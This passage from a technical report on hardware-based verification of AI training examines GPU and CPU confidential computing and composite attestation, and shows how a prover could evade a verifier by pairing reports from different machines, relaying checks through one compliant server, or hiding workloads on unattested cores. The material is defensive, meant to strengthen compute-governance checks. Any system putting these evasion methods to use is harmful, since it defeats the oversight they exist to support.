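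The GSP's firmware normally comes with the driver, which copies it into unprotected host memory. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of the firmware before running it, and that part then loads and checks the rest. The hypervisor could alter the firmware in unprotected memory, but the altered copy would fail the signature check.

A host normally reaches a GPU's control registers and memory through address ranges on PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the CPU. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most registers and from the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that holds the guest's code and data. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's 16 MB register range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%,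 or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain why these remain readable.

Servers also have access points intended for maintenance. One is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets technicians control the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU in confidential mode gives the controller only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port.

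### The SPDM session

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but the hypervisor can see all the messages between them. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for identifying devices and agreeing on keys. The driver opens the session and the GSP responds. The two sides then perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which in simplified form works as follows. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, where g is a public number. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends gᵇ. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number:

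(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The arithmetic uses a number system where nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from gᵃ, so an observer who sees both messages still cannot compute the result.

The exchange alone does not identify the other side. A hypervisor could intercept the messages and set up one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, then read everything that passed between them. SPDM prevents this by having the device sign the exchange with a key from its certificate chain.

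The driver and the GPU derive all their later keys from the shared secret, 44 of them on an H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 are for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight logical copy engines has separate keys for each direction and for kernel and user software (8 × 2 × 2 = 32).

### How the guest checks and accepts the GPU

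Software in the guest then checks the GPU's identity and state, much as a verifier checks an SEV-SNP report. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, and replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

The GPU signs its report with an attestation key that it derives from its fused secret and firmware measurements, so different firmware leads to a different key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and GPU firmware versions, which the guest's software uses to look up the right reference values.

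If everything matches, the guest can put the GPU into a state called READY. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can run only after successful attestation, but Gu and colleagues describe the last step as a choice the guest's user makes after seeing the result. This difference matters when the prover is the user, because the READY state is good evidence of a proper check only if the guest's own measurements show that the guest ran the right checking software.

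NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If someone later unplugged the GPU and attached another, the new one would not have the session keys and could not decrypt the guest's traffic. Resetting the original GPU destroys its keys and wipes its protected memory, so the guest would have to start a new session.

### How one block of data reaches the GPU

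Suppose the optimizer runs on the host, and the CPU has just updated a block of weights that the GPU needs for the next training cycle. The block is in the guest's private memory. Devices normally fetch data through direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU's cores, but TDX and SEV-SNP by default keep devices out of private memory. The guest therefore sets aside a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both the guest and the GPU can read and write. The hypervisor can also read and write this area, so the guest encrypts everything it puts there.

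| Step | Form of the block | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guest's private memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, plain inside the CPU | The guest |
| 2. Guest encrypts a copy with a session key | Encrypted copy, with an authentication tag | The guest |
| 3. Bounce buffer in shared memory | Encrypted, with tag | Nobody without the session key |
| 4. PCIe link to the GPU | Encrypted, with tag | Nobody without the session key |
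| 5. GPU's copy engine checks the tag and decrypts | Plain inside the GPU | The GPU |
| 6. Protected region of GPU memory | Plain | Programs that the guest runs on the GPU |

Gradients return by the same path. The copy engine encrypts them with the key for the return direction and writes them to the bounce buffer. The guest then copies them into private memory and decrypts them.

The link uses AES-GCM, which works differently from the AES-XTS encryption of host memory. In simplified form:

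C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

P and C are again the data and the ciphertext, and S is a stream of bits that AES generates from the session key K and a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). The IV changes with every message, so the link avoids the repeated ciphertexts of AES-XTS, and an observer cannot tell when the same weights are sent twice. AES-GCM also computes the authentication tag from the key, the IV and the ciphertext, so the receiver can detect any change.

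Each side keeps its own count of the IV. If an attacker recorded a message and sent it again, the GPU would check it against the current IV, and the tag would not match. The link therefore detects physical replay, which host memory under TDX or SEV-SNP does not. But this protection begins only when the guest encrypts the block, so a prover who had already restored old weights in host memory could have the guest encrypt and send them, and the GPU would accept them as a valid new message.

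The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU has to compute with them. NVIDIA places this memory in the same package as the GPU chip, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from the threats that confidential mode is meant to withstand. Gu and colleagues also exclude them, noting that an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

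### What the hypervisor can still see and change

Encrypting the contents leaves other information exposed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined this in an independent study of the H100. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so they reconstructed it by changing the open-source parts of the driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, loading modified libraries to observe the closed parts indirectly, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but it did not support multiple confidential GPUs in one guest, so they gave the guest a single H100.

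They identified six kinds of traffic between the guest and the GPU:

- Management commands. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable. This includes sequence numbers, the number of elements in each message, and pointers to the next command to read or write. A table in shared memory also lists where every part of the command queue is. A hypervisor could follow the driver's activity, and by changing the pointers it might reorder, repeat or skip commands.
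- Memory transfers through the GSP. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of up to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate their size from the timing.
- Memory faults, which occur when a program uses an invalid address. The GPU encrypts the details, but a visible pointer moves whenever a new fault occurs. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.
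- Unified memory, a feature that moves data between the CPU and GPU automatically. Some of the queues that start this process are unprotected, and an attacker might redirect the GPU to a false list of commands. The GPU checks signatures on these commands, which may stop it from running altered ones.
- Memory wiping. The driver signs its instructions to erase freed GPU memory but does not encrypt them. The signal that reports a completed wipe has no protection, so a hypervisor could tamper with it.
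- CUDA programs. This traffic includes the weights and training data themselves, but closed-source software handles it, and Gu and colleagues could not confirm how.

The last item also affects the account above of the block of weights. NVIDIA's white paper describes the encryption and the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues observed the CUDA software requesting the copy engines' keys, which fits that description, but they present their own account of the CUDA traffic as informed speculation.

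They conclude that NVIDIA protects most bulk data and commands but leaves some metadata, timing and coordination signals exposed. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommend encrypting the metadata and making transfer times harder to interpret. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, while NVIDIA's July 2026 benchmarks use version 595, so some details may have changed.

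Leaks are the main concern for a cloud customer, but a governance verifier should worry more about tampering, because the prover usually owns the data already. Suppose the verifier has approved the guest's software, but the prover controls the hypervisor. If the prover could skip or repeat commands on their way to the GPU, the guest's records might no longer match what the GPU did. Gu and colleagues say that such manipulation is possible and that it would partially compromise integrity. Outsiders would find it hard to rule out this kind of attack because the software is closed.

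### Direct access without a bounce buffer

The bounce buffer requires an extra copy of all data and makes the CPU's cores do the encryption, which slows transfers. Two PCIe standards offer an alternative. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a guest admit a device to its trusted execution environment, after which the device can read and write the guest's private memory directly. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects data on the PCIe link, using hardware at each end instead of software to encrypt and decrypt it.

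With both in place, the GPU would request the block of weights directly from private memory. The CPU's memory controller would decrypt the block, and the hardware would encrypt it again for the link. No copy would pass through memory that the hypervisor can read, and someone with a probe on the link would still see only encrypted data.

Direct access also makes it more important for the guest to check the GPU properly before admitting it. With bounce buffers, a GPU can reach only the shared pages, so even a counterfeit one could not read the rest of the guest's memory. Once the guest admits a GPU through TDISP, the GPU can also reach any other memory the guest has opened to it.

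The GPU and the CPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. Intel's CPU version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O). For NVIDIA, the feature needs a Blackwell GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one passage as an option for systems with suitable firmware and drivers, and in another as a future feature, so it was probably not in wide use when they wrote in August 2025. Gu and colleagues could not test it because their platform did not offer it.

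### Several GPUs in one guest

The GPUs in the example server exchange most of their results over NVLink, without involving the host. Whether NVIDIA encrypts NVLink depends on the GPU's generation.

| Mode | GPUs in one protected environment | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, bounce buffer | No other GPU in the guest |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, bounce buffer | Not encrypted, assumed safe |
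| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, bounce buffer or TDISP | No other GPU in the guest |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted, bounce buffer or TDISP | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In single-GPU mode, each confidential virtual machine can have only one GPU. The Dell server in NVIDIA's reference configuration works this way, with eight Blackwell RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. To use all eight, the operator would have to run eight guests, and a verifier would need to check each one. This suits smaller jobs such as running a finished model. Training across the GPUs would be awkward because the guests would have to exchange their results through the host.

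Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives one guest all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The guest and the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, but the GPUs send data to one another over NVLink unencrypted. Other guests on the same machine cannot read that data because they cannot use the switches, but a person with the right equipment and access to the circuit board might be able to. NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against devices that tap a bus, such as PCIe or the connection to ordinary memory chips. NVLink has no such protection in this mode, although it carries the gradients that determine the next version of the model. A verifier who relied on Hopper servers would have to inspect the hardware or assume that the prover had not tampered with these links.

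Blackwell removes this assumption. Its GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The feature arrived some time after the chips. When a user in the thread found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, the reply was that support for the B200 would come in a later release. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on both its B200 and B300 platforms.

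The example server could therefore run as a single guest with all eight B300s and encrypt the links between the CPUs and GPUs and among the GPUs. NVIDIA's tests in July 2026 used a similar setup, a B300 system with Intel TDX and a guest with 256 virtual processors. A guest of that size can do all the host's usual work in training, including an optimizer update on the CPU.

The protected environment would still end at the edge of the server. The Hopper and Blackwell modes in NVIDIA's white paper cover at most eight GPUs, while a large training run may use thousands. Confidential virtual machines treat network cards as untrusted devices. Gu and colleagues explain that software in the guest usually encrypts network traffic before it leaves. This is harder in the example server, where the network cards connect directly to the GPUs so that data can bypass the host. A verifier would need to know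 how the operator protects these transfers, because gradients from other servers affect the weights as much as gradients computed locally.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected environment from one server to a rack. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts data on every bus. The host CPUs are NVIDIA's own. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that each Vera CPU has 88 Arm-compatible cores, 1.5 TB of memory and its own confidential-computing feature. The rack therefore does not use TDX or SEV-SNP. Together, the 36 CPUs have 3,168 cores and 54 TB of system memory inside the protected environment.

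Vera's link to the GPUs is also much faster than PCIe. It carries 1.8 TB/s per CPU, and there are two GPUs for every CPU, so each GPU has about 900 GB/s, roughly seven times the 128 GB/s in the example server. A faster link makes it more practical to keep optimizer state in host memory or run parts of training on the CPU, so a verifier has more reason to check the host too.

Rubin systems with Intel or AMD processors still rely on two chip makers for protection. Sina reports that NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to the DGX Rubin NVL8, the successor to the example server. That machine keeps the same pair of Xeons, so Intel's TDX would protect the host and NVIDIA's technology would protect the GPUs.

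## How is the evidence from the CPU and the GPU joined into one result?

Suppose the example server runs one confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs. A verifier receives nine signed documents: a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a report from each GPU. The quote's certificates lead to Intel, and the GPU reports' certificates lead to NVIDIA. Each company supplies its own reference data and runs its own attestation service.

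All nine documents can be valid without coming from one machine. A prover could take the quote from a server in one building and the GPU reports from a server in another. The nonce would not reveal this, because the prover could pass the same nonce to both servers and get a fresh answer from each. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues got a check to accept another computer's GPU attestation. Valid reports also do not show that the chips are working on the same job. The guest that runs the approved training program might have no GPUs, while another guest uses them for something else.

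Composite attestation produces one result that covers a confidential virtual machine and the GPUs attached to it. Their reports are easy to put into one file but harder to bind, which means giving the verifier evidence that they belong together.

### A common format for the result

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a format for such results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026). The format is for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud that combine a TDX guest with NVIDIA GPUs. The engineers want customers to be able to read results from different attestation services in the same way. They submitted the proposal to the IETF as individuals, and the IETF's page for the May 2026 version lists no working group. The July version changes the prefix of many field names from "azurevm" to "tpm", which suggests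 that the companies hope the format will be used beyond Azure.

An attestation service checks evidence from three sources and issues one signed token. The TDX quote covers the processor, the TDX module and the guest's measurements. A virtual TPM in the guest records how the operating system started, and each GPU signs its own report. The token format does not specify how the service collects the evidence. In Intel's product, a client program inside the guest collects it.

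The optional field `ear_all_submods_bound` records whether the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Kostal and colleagues define the field but don't prescribe a method of proof, so a verifier has to find out what a given service did before writing "true".

The format follows an all-or-nothing rule, under which a customer should release secrets only if every part is trusted and bound to the rest. It also makes two assumptions:

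- The hardware stays the same after setup. The operator must block changes such as plugging in a new GPU, because the token describes the machine only at the moment when the service's client collected the evidence.
- The GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over links such as NVLink.

The assumption about NVLink conflicts with training, where GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink in every cycle. A version of the format for governance would have to cover these links instead of ruling them out.

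### Reading a sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a complete sample token with one GPU. These are the fields that matter most to a verifier:

| Part | Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole token | `nbf`, `exp` | Eight hours apart | Start and end of the token's validity |
| | `ear_status` | affirming | Overall result |
| | `ear_all_submods_bound` | true | The parts belong together |
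| TDX | `ear_status` | affirming | Result for the processor and TDX |
| | `tdx_mrtd`, `tdx_rtmr0` to `tdx_rtmr3` | Five hashes | Launch and runtime measurements |
| | `tdx_td_attributes_debug` | false | The hypervisor cannot use debug mode to read the guest |
| | `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | The platform lacks security updates |
| | `platform_instance_id` | 2ba7336c… | Identifier of the physical platform |
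| Guest | `secureboot` | true | The guest started with secure boot enabled |
| | `tpm_attested_pcrs` | 0 to 7 | Virtual TPM registers that the service checked |
| | `ephemeral-transfer-keys` | A public key | Key for sending secrets to the guest |
| GPU 0 | `ear_status` | affirming | Result for the GPU |
| | `ear_nvidia_purpose` | CC-Bounce-Buffer | The GPU exchanges data through a bounce buffer |
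| | `nonce_match` | true | The GPU's report is fresh |
| | `unmatched_env` | Fuses, some firmware | Components without reference values |

A verifier who read only the overall result would miss two problems. The processor's status is "OutOfDate", and the token lists two Intel security advisories that explain why, yet the TDX part is still "affirming". The GPU part is also "affirming", although the service had no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to set the overall status to the lowest status among the parts, but that would not help here because every part has the same status.

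The sample's values are illustrative and seem to come from more than one system. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, but the matched components belong to a GB100, a Blackwell chip. The "true" in the binding field is therefore also a placeholder.

Even with a real token, the verifier would need its own list of approved measurements and a rule on how long a prover may delay security updates. It would also have to decide whether to trust the company that signed the token. Kostal and colleagues designed the token for a customer who withholds a decryption key until the machine passes. A governance verifier often has nothing to withhold, because the prover already owns the model and the data, so a failed check has consequences only if a law or treaty provides them.

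### Intel's and NVIDIA's services

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, already offers a combined check. Intel describes the sequence:

1. The client program in the guest collects the TDX quote and asks the NVIDIA driver for the GPU reports.
2. It sends them all to Intel Trust Authority. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, as many as the example server has.
3. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
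4. NRAS compares the GPUs' measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. It returns a signed token with one overall result and a separate entry for each GPU.
5. Intel's service checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token, copies the contents into its own token and signs that.

The separate entries show which GPU failed. In one of Intel's examples, the second GPU's driver and firmware versions do not match the reference values, so the overall result is "false", but the first GPU's entry still shows a pass. An operator could take the second GPU out of service and repeat the attestation.

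NRAS does not check the CPU's evidence, and its part of the token contains nothing about the CPU. Intel's combined token covers both the CPU and the GPU, but the sample has no field like `ear_all_submods_bound`. Intel also states that the GPU may be "local or remote", provided its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. The combined token therefore shows that a guest and some GPUs passed their checks in one request, but not, on its own, that they share a machine.

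Intel's sample token expires after five minutes, compared with eight hours in the sample from Kostal and colleagues. A shorter lifetime gives a prover less time to change the machine while the token remains valid, but it requires more frequent checks. Those checks depend on NVIDIA. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no combined token. Customers can run NVIDIA's checking software locally instead, though it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A government that wanted to verify a rival's data centres would have to accept this dependence or obtain the data some other way.

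### A test in Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt to use both kinds of attestation on a real cloud service. CENSUS, a security company, had early access to Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. Intel's combined method did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the engineers linked the two checks themselves:

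1. The client sends a nonce to the guest.
2. The guest creates a key pair and a certificate. It then requests a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the guest and confirms that the guest uses the same certificate.
5. Over this connection, the client asks for a GPU check. The guest creates a second nonce, confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready, obtains a token for it and returns the token.
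6. The client checks the token and uploads its program over the same connection.

The certificate links the two checks because only someone with the private key that the attested guest created can return the GPU's result. However, the client never challenges the GPU directly. The guest chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client relies on the guest's software to request a new report from the right GPU.

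That software includes the NVIDIA driver. The GPU's report contains hashes of the firmware that the driver loads, but it does not cover the driver itself. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere when the guest and the GPU set up their encrypted session, and recommends checking the driver through the CPU's attestation. The GPU's report also omits the GPU's READY state. The link between the CPU and the GPU is therefore only as trustworthy as the guest's own measurements.

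The engineers could reproduce some of those measurements. Starting from a public Ubuntu image, they calculated RTMR 1, which covers the kernel, and their value matched the one in the quote. They reproduced the MRTD with a Google tool, although Google does not publish the source code of the virtual firmware that the MRTD measures. They also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the right hash, but they found no official way to do the same for the TDX module.

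CENSUS is also wary of relying on Intel's service. A client that accepts the service's token without comparing it with the original quote is trusting the service instead of the hardware, and a bug the engineers found during testing showed that the risk was real. CENSUS adds that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a platform's attestation key, so it could sign an altered quote that would pass the certificate check. CENSUS considers this unlikely. A cloud customer may well accept that judgement, but a foreign government might worry that the US government could compel Intel to sign an altered quote.

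The test covered one cloud and one GPU generation, and did not include a training run. But it shows that a capable team could join the evidence by hand in early 2025, with most of the security depending on software inside the guest.

### Putting one report inside another

*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had already addressed mismatched reports when combining SEV-SNP evidence with evidence from a TPM chip. If the two components attest independently, an attacker can pair a good report from one machine with a good report from another. *CCxTrust* prevents this by nesting the reports. Either the TPM signs a document that contains the SEV-SNP report, or the SEV-SNP report incorporates the TPM's. The outer signature covers both, so nobody can later swap the inner report.

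The prototype ran on one AMD server with a TPM chip. Generating an SEV-SNP report took 10 milliseconds and a TPM report 15. The nested report took 19 milliseconds, 24% less than the two separate reports together. Checking the nested report took 16 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the separate reports. The tests did not include a GPU, although the design has a place for one.

Nesting alone does not prove that both reports come from the same machine, because whoever requests the outer signature could supply an inner report from a different one. Shang and colleagues therefore add a registration step, in which an authority controlled by the cluster's owner checks each server that joins and certifies its keys. This suits a company protecting its own cluster. In governance, however, the owner is the prover, so someone else would have to run the authority.

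A guest on the example server could apply the same idea to GPU reports without new hardware. It could use the 64 bytes that a guest may add to a TDX quote:

added data = SHA-512(verifier's nonce, connection key, GPU report 0, …, GPU report 7)

The SHA-512 hash function outputs exactly 64 bytes. Intel's signature chain would then cover all eight GPU reports. If each GPU also used the verifier's nonce, the verifier would know every report was new. The verifier would still have to trust the guest's measured software to include the reports of the GPUs it actually uses.

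### How a genuine report can come from the wrong machine

The verifier also needs to know that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one described in the report. Secure internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). They begin with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this handshake. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* already warned in 2018 that a compromised machine could present the properties of a third system, also under the attacker's control, as its own.

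One version of the problem is a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects a client's connection to a different machine that passes the same checks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. These protocols allow diversion because the client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack. That condition is normally met in governance, because the prover has physical access to all its machines.

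A relay attack goes further. Suppose the attacker has obtained the private key that a genuine guest uses for its TLS connections:

1. The client tries to connect to the guest but reaches the attacker's machine.
2. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the guest, which returns a fresh report containing the nonce and the guest's public key.
3. The attacker passes the report to the client and uses the stolen private key to complete the handshake.
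4. The client accepts the report and sends its data to the attacker.

Everything in the report is true, but it describes a different machine.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of preventing this. Each puts a different value into the report to tie it to the connection:

- a nonce that the client sends as part of TLS
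- a separate nonce for attestation
- an "early exporter", a value that TLS can derive at the start of a connection
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- the attestation nonce with both the early exporter and the public key

Sardar and colleagues modelled seven methods that send the evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and proved that none of the seven prevents relay attacks. They argue that the report must depend on a secret that only the client and the server share, and they doubt that attestation during the handshake can, by itself, tie a report to the keys that later encrypt the data.

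These results assume that the TLS key has leaked, and researchers disagree about how easily that could happen. *TEE Anchor* treats a report that includes the server's certificate as robust, because under its assumptions a leak would require a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues point out that ordinary software in the guest creates the key, so a software flaw or poor random numbers could expose it without physical access. The dispute matters less for governance, since the prover has physical access anyway. The method CENSUS used has the same weakness. It put a nonce and a hash of the server's certificate into the quote, so someone who stole the private key could impersonate the guest.

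In governance, relay would also serve a different purpose from the data theft that cloud customers fear. A prover could keep one compliant server to answer the checks meant for many others. If the verifier identified servers only by their network addresses, the prover might not even need a stolen key, because it controls the network and could direct every request to the same machine.

### What the standards groups are doing

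The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake, and *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Both sides of a connection can derive a value from its secret keys, and the guest can include this value in its report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the guest, with different keys, so the value in a relayed report would not match the one the client derives. *TEE Anchor* also says this approach should prevent relay.

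Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and the resulting public vulnerability entry, from March 2026, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Some developers have already switched. Privasys, which develops confidential-computing software, dropped attestation during the handshake from two of its projects in September 2026. According to the researchers, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable that month. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses.

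The IETF has a working group on this, called SEAT. In March 2026, its chairs said that the group must adopt a document on use cases before it compares and adopts solutions (IETF, *SEAT Working Group meeting*). By July it had adopted one, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026). The two rival proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, received new versions in September (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*). Both were still individual drafts, so a governance scheme that needed a finished standard would have to wait.

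### The bindings a governance verifier needs

A cloud customer may be satisfied with any genuine machine that runs the right software. A governance verifier has to account for particular machines, which takes three bindings:

| Binding | What it prevents | Evidence available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to CPU | Combining reports from different machines or jobs | Encrypted session between the guest and the GPU; measurements of the guest's software | A standard proof that the parts belong together |
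| Both to serial numbers | One server answering for many | Platform and GPU identifiers in the tokens | A trustworthy list of the prover's hardware |
| Both to a place | Moving servers to an undeclared site | None in either sample token | Inspection, seals or a location check |

To check the serial numbers, the verifier could record the identifier of each platform and its eight GPUs during an inspection, and later reject any token with a different combination. For Gloria Z's data centre, the list would have 1,250 platforms and 10,000 GPUs, and the verifier would have to update it whenever the prover replaced a faulty part. On AMD hosts, the verifier would need reports signed with the VCEK, not the VLEK. Without an inspection, it would need a list from the chip makers or another trusted source. Participants in the SEAT discussions have also asked how anyone who relies on a report can obtain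 genuine platform and chip identifiers.

*TEE Anchor* suggests that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a customer can tell that a report comes from a trusted site, such as a reputable cloud company's data centre. An endorsement from the prover would not help a governance verifier. An inspector or a treaty body could endorse the machines instead, but this would establish only where a server was on the day of the visit. The prover could move it afterwards without changing its keys or identifiers.

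## Does attesting a virtual machine account for everything the host computes?

Even if a verifier can tie a TDX quote and eight GPU reports to one listed server in a known building, the evidence describes only one confidential virtual machine and its GPUs. The server's CPUs also run the hypervisor, programs in the host's operating system, and any other guests the prover starts. To bring the host inside the governance boundary, the verifier has to account for everything those CPUs do.

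Intel and AMD designed their attestation reports for cloud customers, who want to know that their own virtual machine is safe and have no right to know what other customers on the same host are doing. According to Asad and colleagues, an SEV-SNP report proves that the isolation around a virtual machine is active, but not that the hypervisor behaves correctly outside it.

### What the reports contain about the rest of the host

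Intel's specification lists every field in the body of a version 4 quote: the TDX module's hash and version, the guest's attributes, identifiers and measurements, and 64 bytes that the guest supplies. AMD's report has more fields but a similar scope.

| What the verifier may want to know | TDX quote | SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Software the guest started with | MRTD and RTMRs | Launch digest |
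| Number of virtual processors in the guest | No field | No field, but the number at launch affects the digest |
| Amount of memory in the guest | No field | No field |
| Other guests on the server | No field | No field |
| Cores and memory outside the guest | No field | No field |
| Host's operating system and hypervisor | No field | No field |
| Settings of the whole machine | A few, from the platform's certificate | A few flags |

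The machine-wide settings describe how the host is configured, not what it computes. Intel's certificate data can show whether each core runs two instruction streams at once and whether the owner can add processors to the platform later. AMD's flags cover the same core setting and show whether the memory uses error correction.

AMD also lets the hypervisor put 32 bytes of its own data into a guest's reports. A prover could enter the hash of an approved hypervisor there while running a different one. The hypervisor can also request a report from the Secure Processor without involving the guest, but that report still describes the guest. AMD's list of commands doesn't include one for requesting a report on the hypervisor itself.

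Some identifiers in the reports would help a verifier who received reports from several guests. Every TDX quote from one server can carry the same platform identifier, so the verifier could see that two guests share a machine. AMD gives each guest a report ID that lasts as long as the guest does, so a new ID would show that the prover had replaced or restarted the guest. But if a guest never requests a report, the other guests' reports do not show that it exists.

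Cloud customers may not get full evidence even about their own guest. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation for a confidential virtual machine, beginning with the processor and the platform's firmware. It notes that cloud companies do not always provide evidence for the whole software stack, so customers often learn how the machine started but little about the code that runs inside it.

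### A guest with 96 of the server's 128 cores

Suppose the prover gives the attested guest 96 of the example server's 128 cores, 1.5 TB of its 2 TB of memory and all eight GPUs. The guest runs an approved training program and every check passes, but the reports contain nothing about the other 32 cores and 0.5 TB of memory.

The unaccounted-for cores and memory may be running only the hypervisor and the host's operating system, but the prover could also use them to run a second guest. At 12 bytes per parameter, 0.5 TB of memory could hold Adam's optimizer state for a model with about 42 billion parameters. If all 1,250 servers in Gloria Z's hypothetical data centre had the same arrangement, 40,000 cores and 625 TB of memory would be unaccounted for. At peak speed, those cores would take three to four months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

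The second guest would have no GPUs, so it would be poorly suited to training a large model by itself. It could still do the host's part of an undeclared run on another server's GPUs, such as updating the weights or running the tests that produce rewards in reinforcement learning.

Even the figure of 96 cores is uncertain. A guest has virtual processors, and the hypervisor decides when each one runs on a physical core. AMD's expected launch digest depends on the number of virtual processors, so a verifier can check how many the guest started with. But the guest can add more later, and the hypervisor could run all 96 virtual processors on 48 physical cores. The guest would be slower, but its report would look the same.

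Now suppose the prover gives the guest 128 virtual processors and 1.95 TB of memory. This helps the verifier account for the server's memory more than for its cores. No other guest can use a private page that this one has accepted, so measured software inside the guest could count its accepted pages and put the total in the report. If the server has 2 TB, at most 50 GB is left for anything else, which is enough for the Adam state of a model with about four billion parameters.

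The verifier would have to know that the server has only 2 TB of memory, because the owner can expand it to 4 TB. The guest's pages must also stay in memory. AMD's firmware includes commands that let the hypervisor move a guest's page out to storage and later restore it, already marked as accepted. A prover could use these commands to borrow memory from an idle guest. Asad and colleagues describe a policy flag that forbids them, and a verifier could require that flag.

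Processor time is harder to account for. The hypervisor can pause any virtual processor, so a guest that gets the cores for three quarters of the day has the same launch measurement as one that gets them all day. Software in the guest could time a known calculation on all 128 virtual processors at once, using a clock that the hypervisor cannot alter. A slow result would suggest something else was using the cores. But the test covers only the seconds it takes to run, and frequent tests would take processor time away from training.

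### Measuring the host itself

A guest's report cannot account for the host's other cores, so the verifier needs evidence about the software that assigns them. Measured boot of the host is one source. A TPM chip on the motherboard stores hashes from each stage of start-up in its registers and signs them together with the verifier's nonce. The signed values identify the host's firmware, bootloader and hypervisor.

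Measured boot records whatever starts, including software that the verifier would reject. *SoK* contrasts it with secure boot, which checks signatures and blocks unsigned code from starting. A verifier would probably want both. The virtual TPM in the sample token from Kostal and colleagues records how the guest started, not how the host did, so it can't replace a physical TPM.

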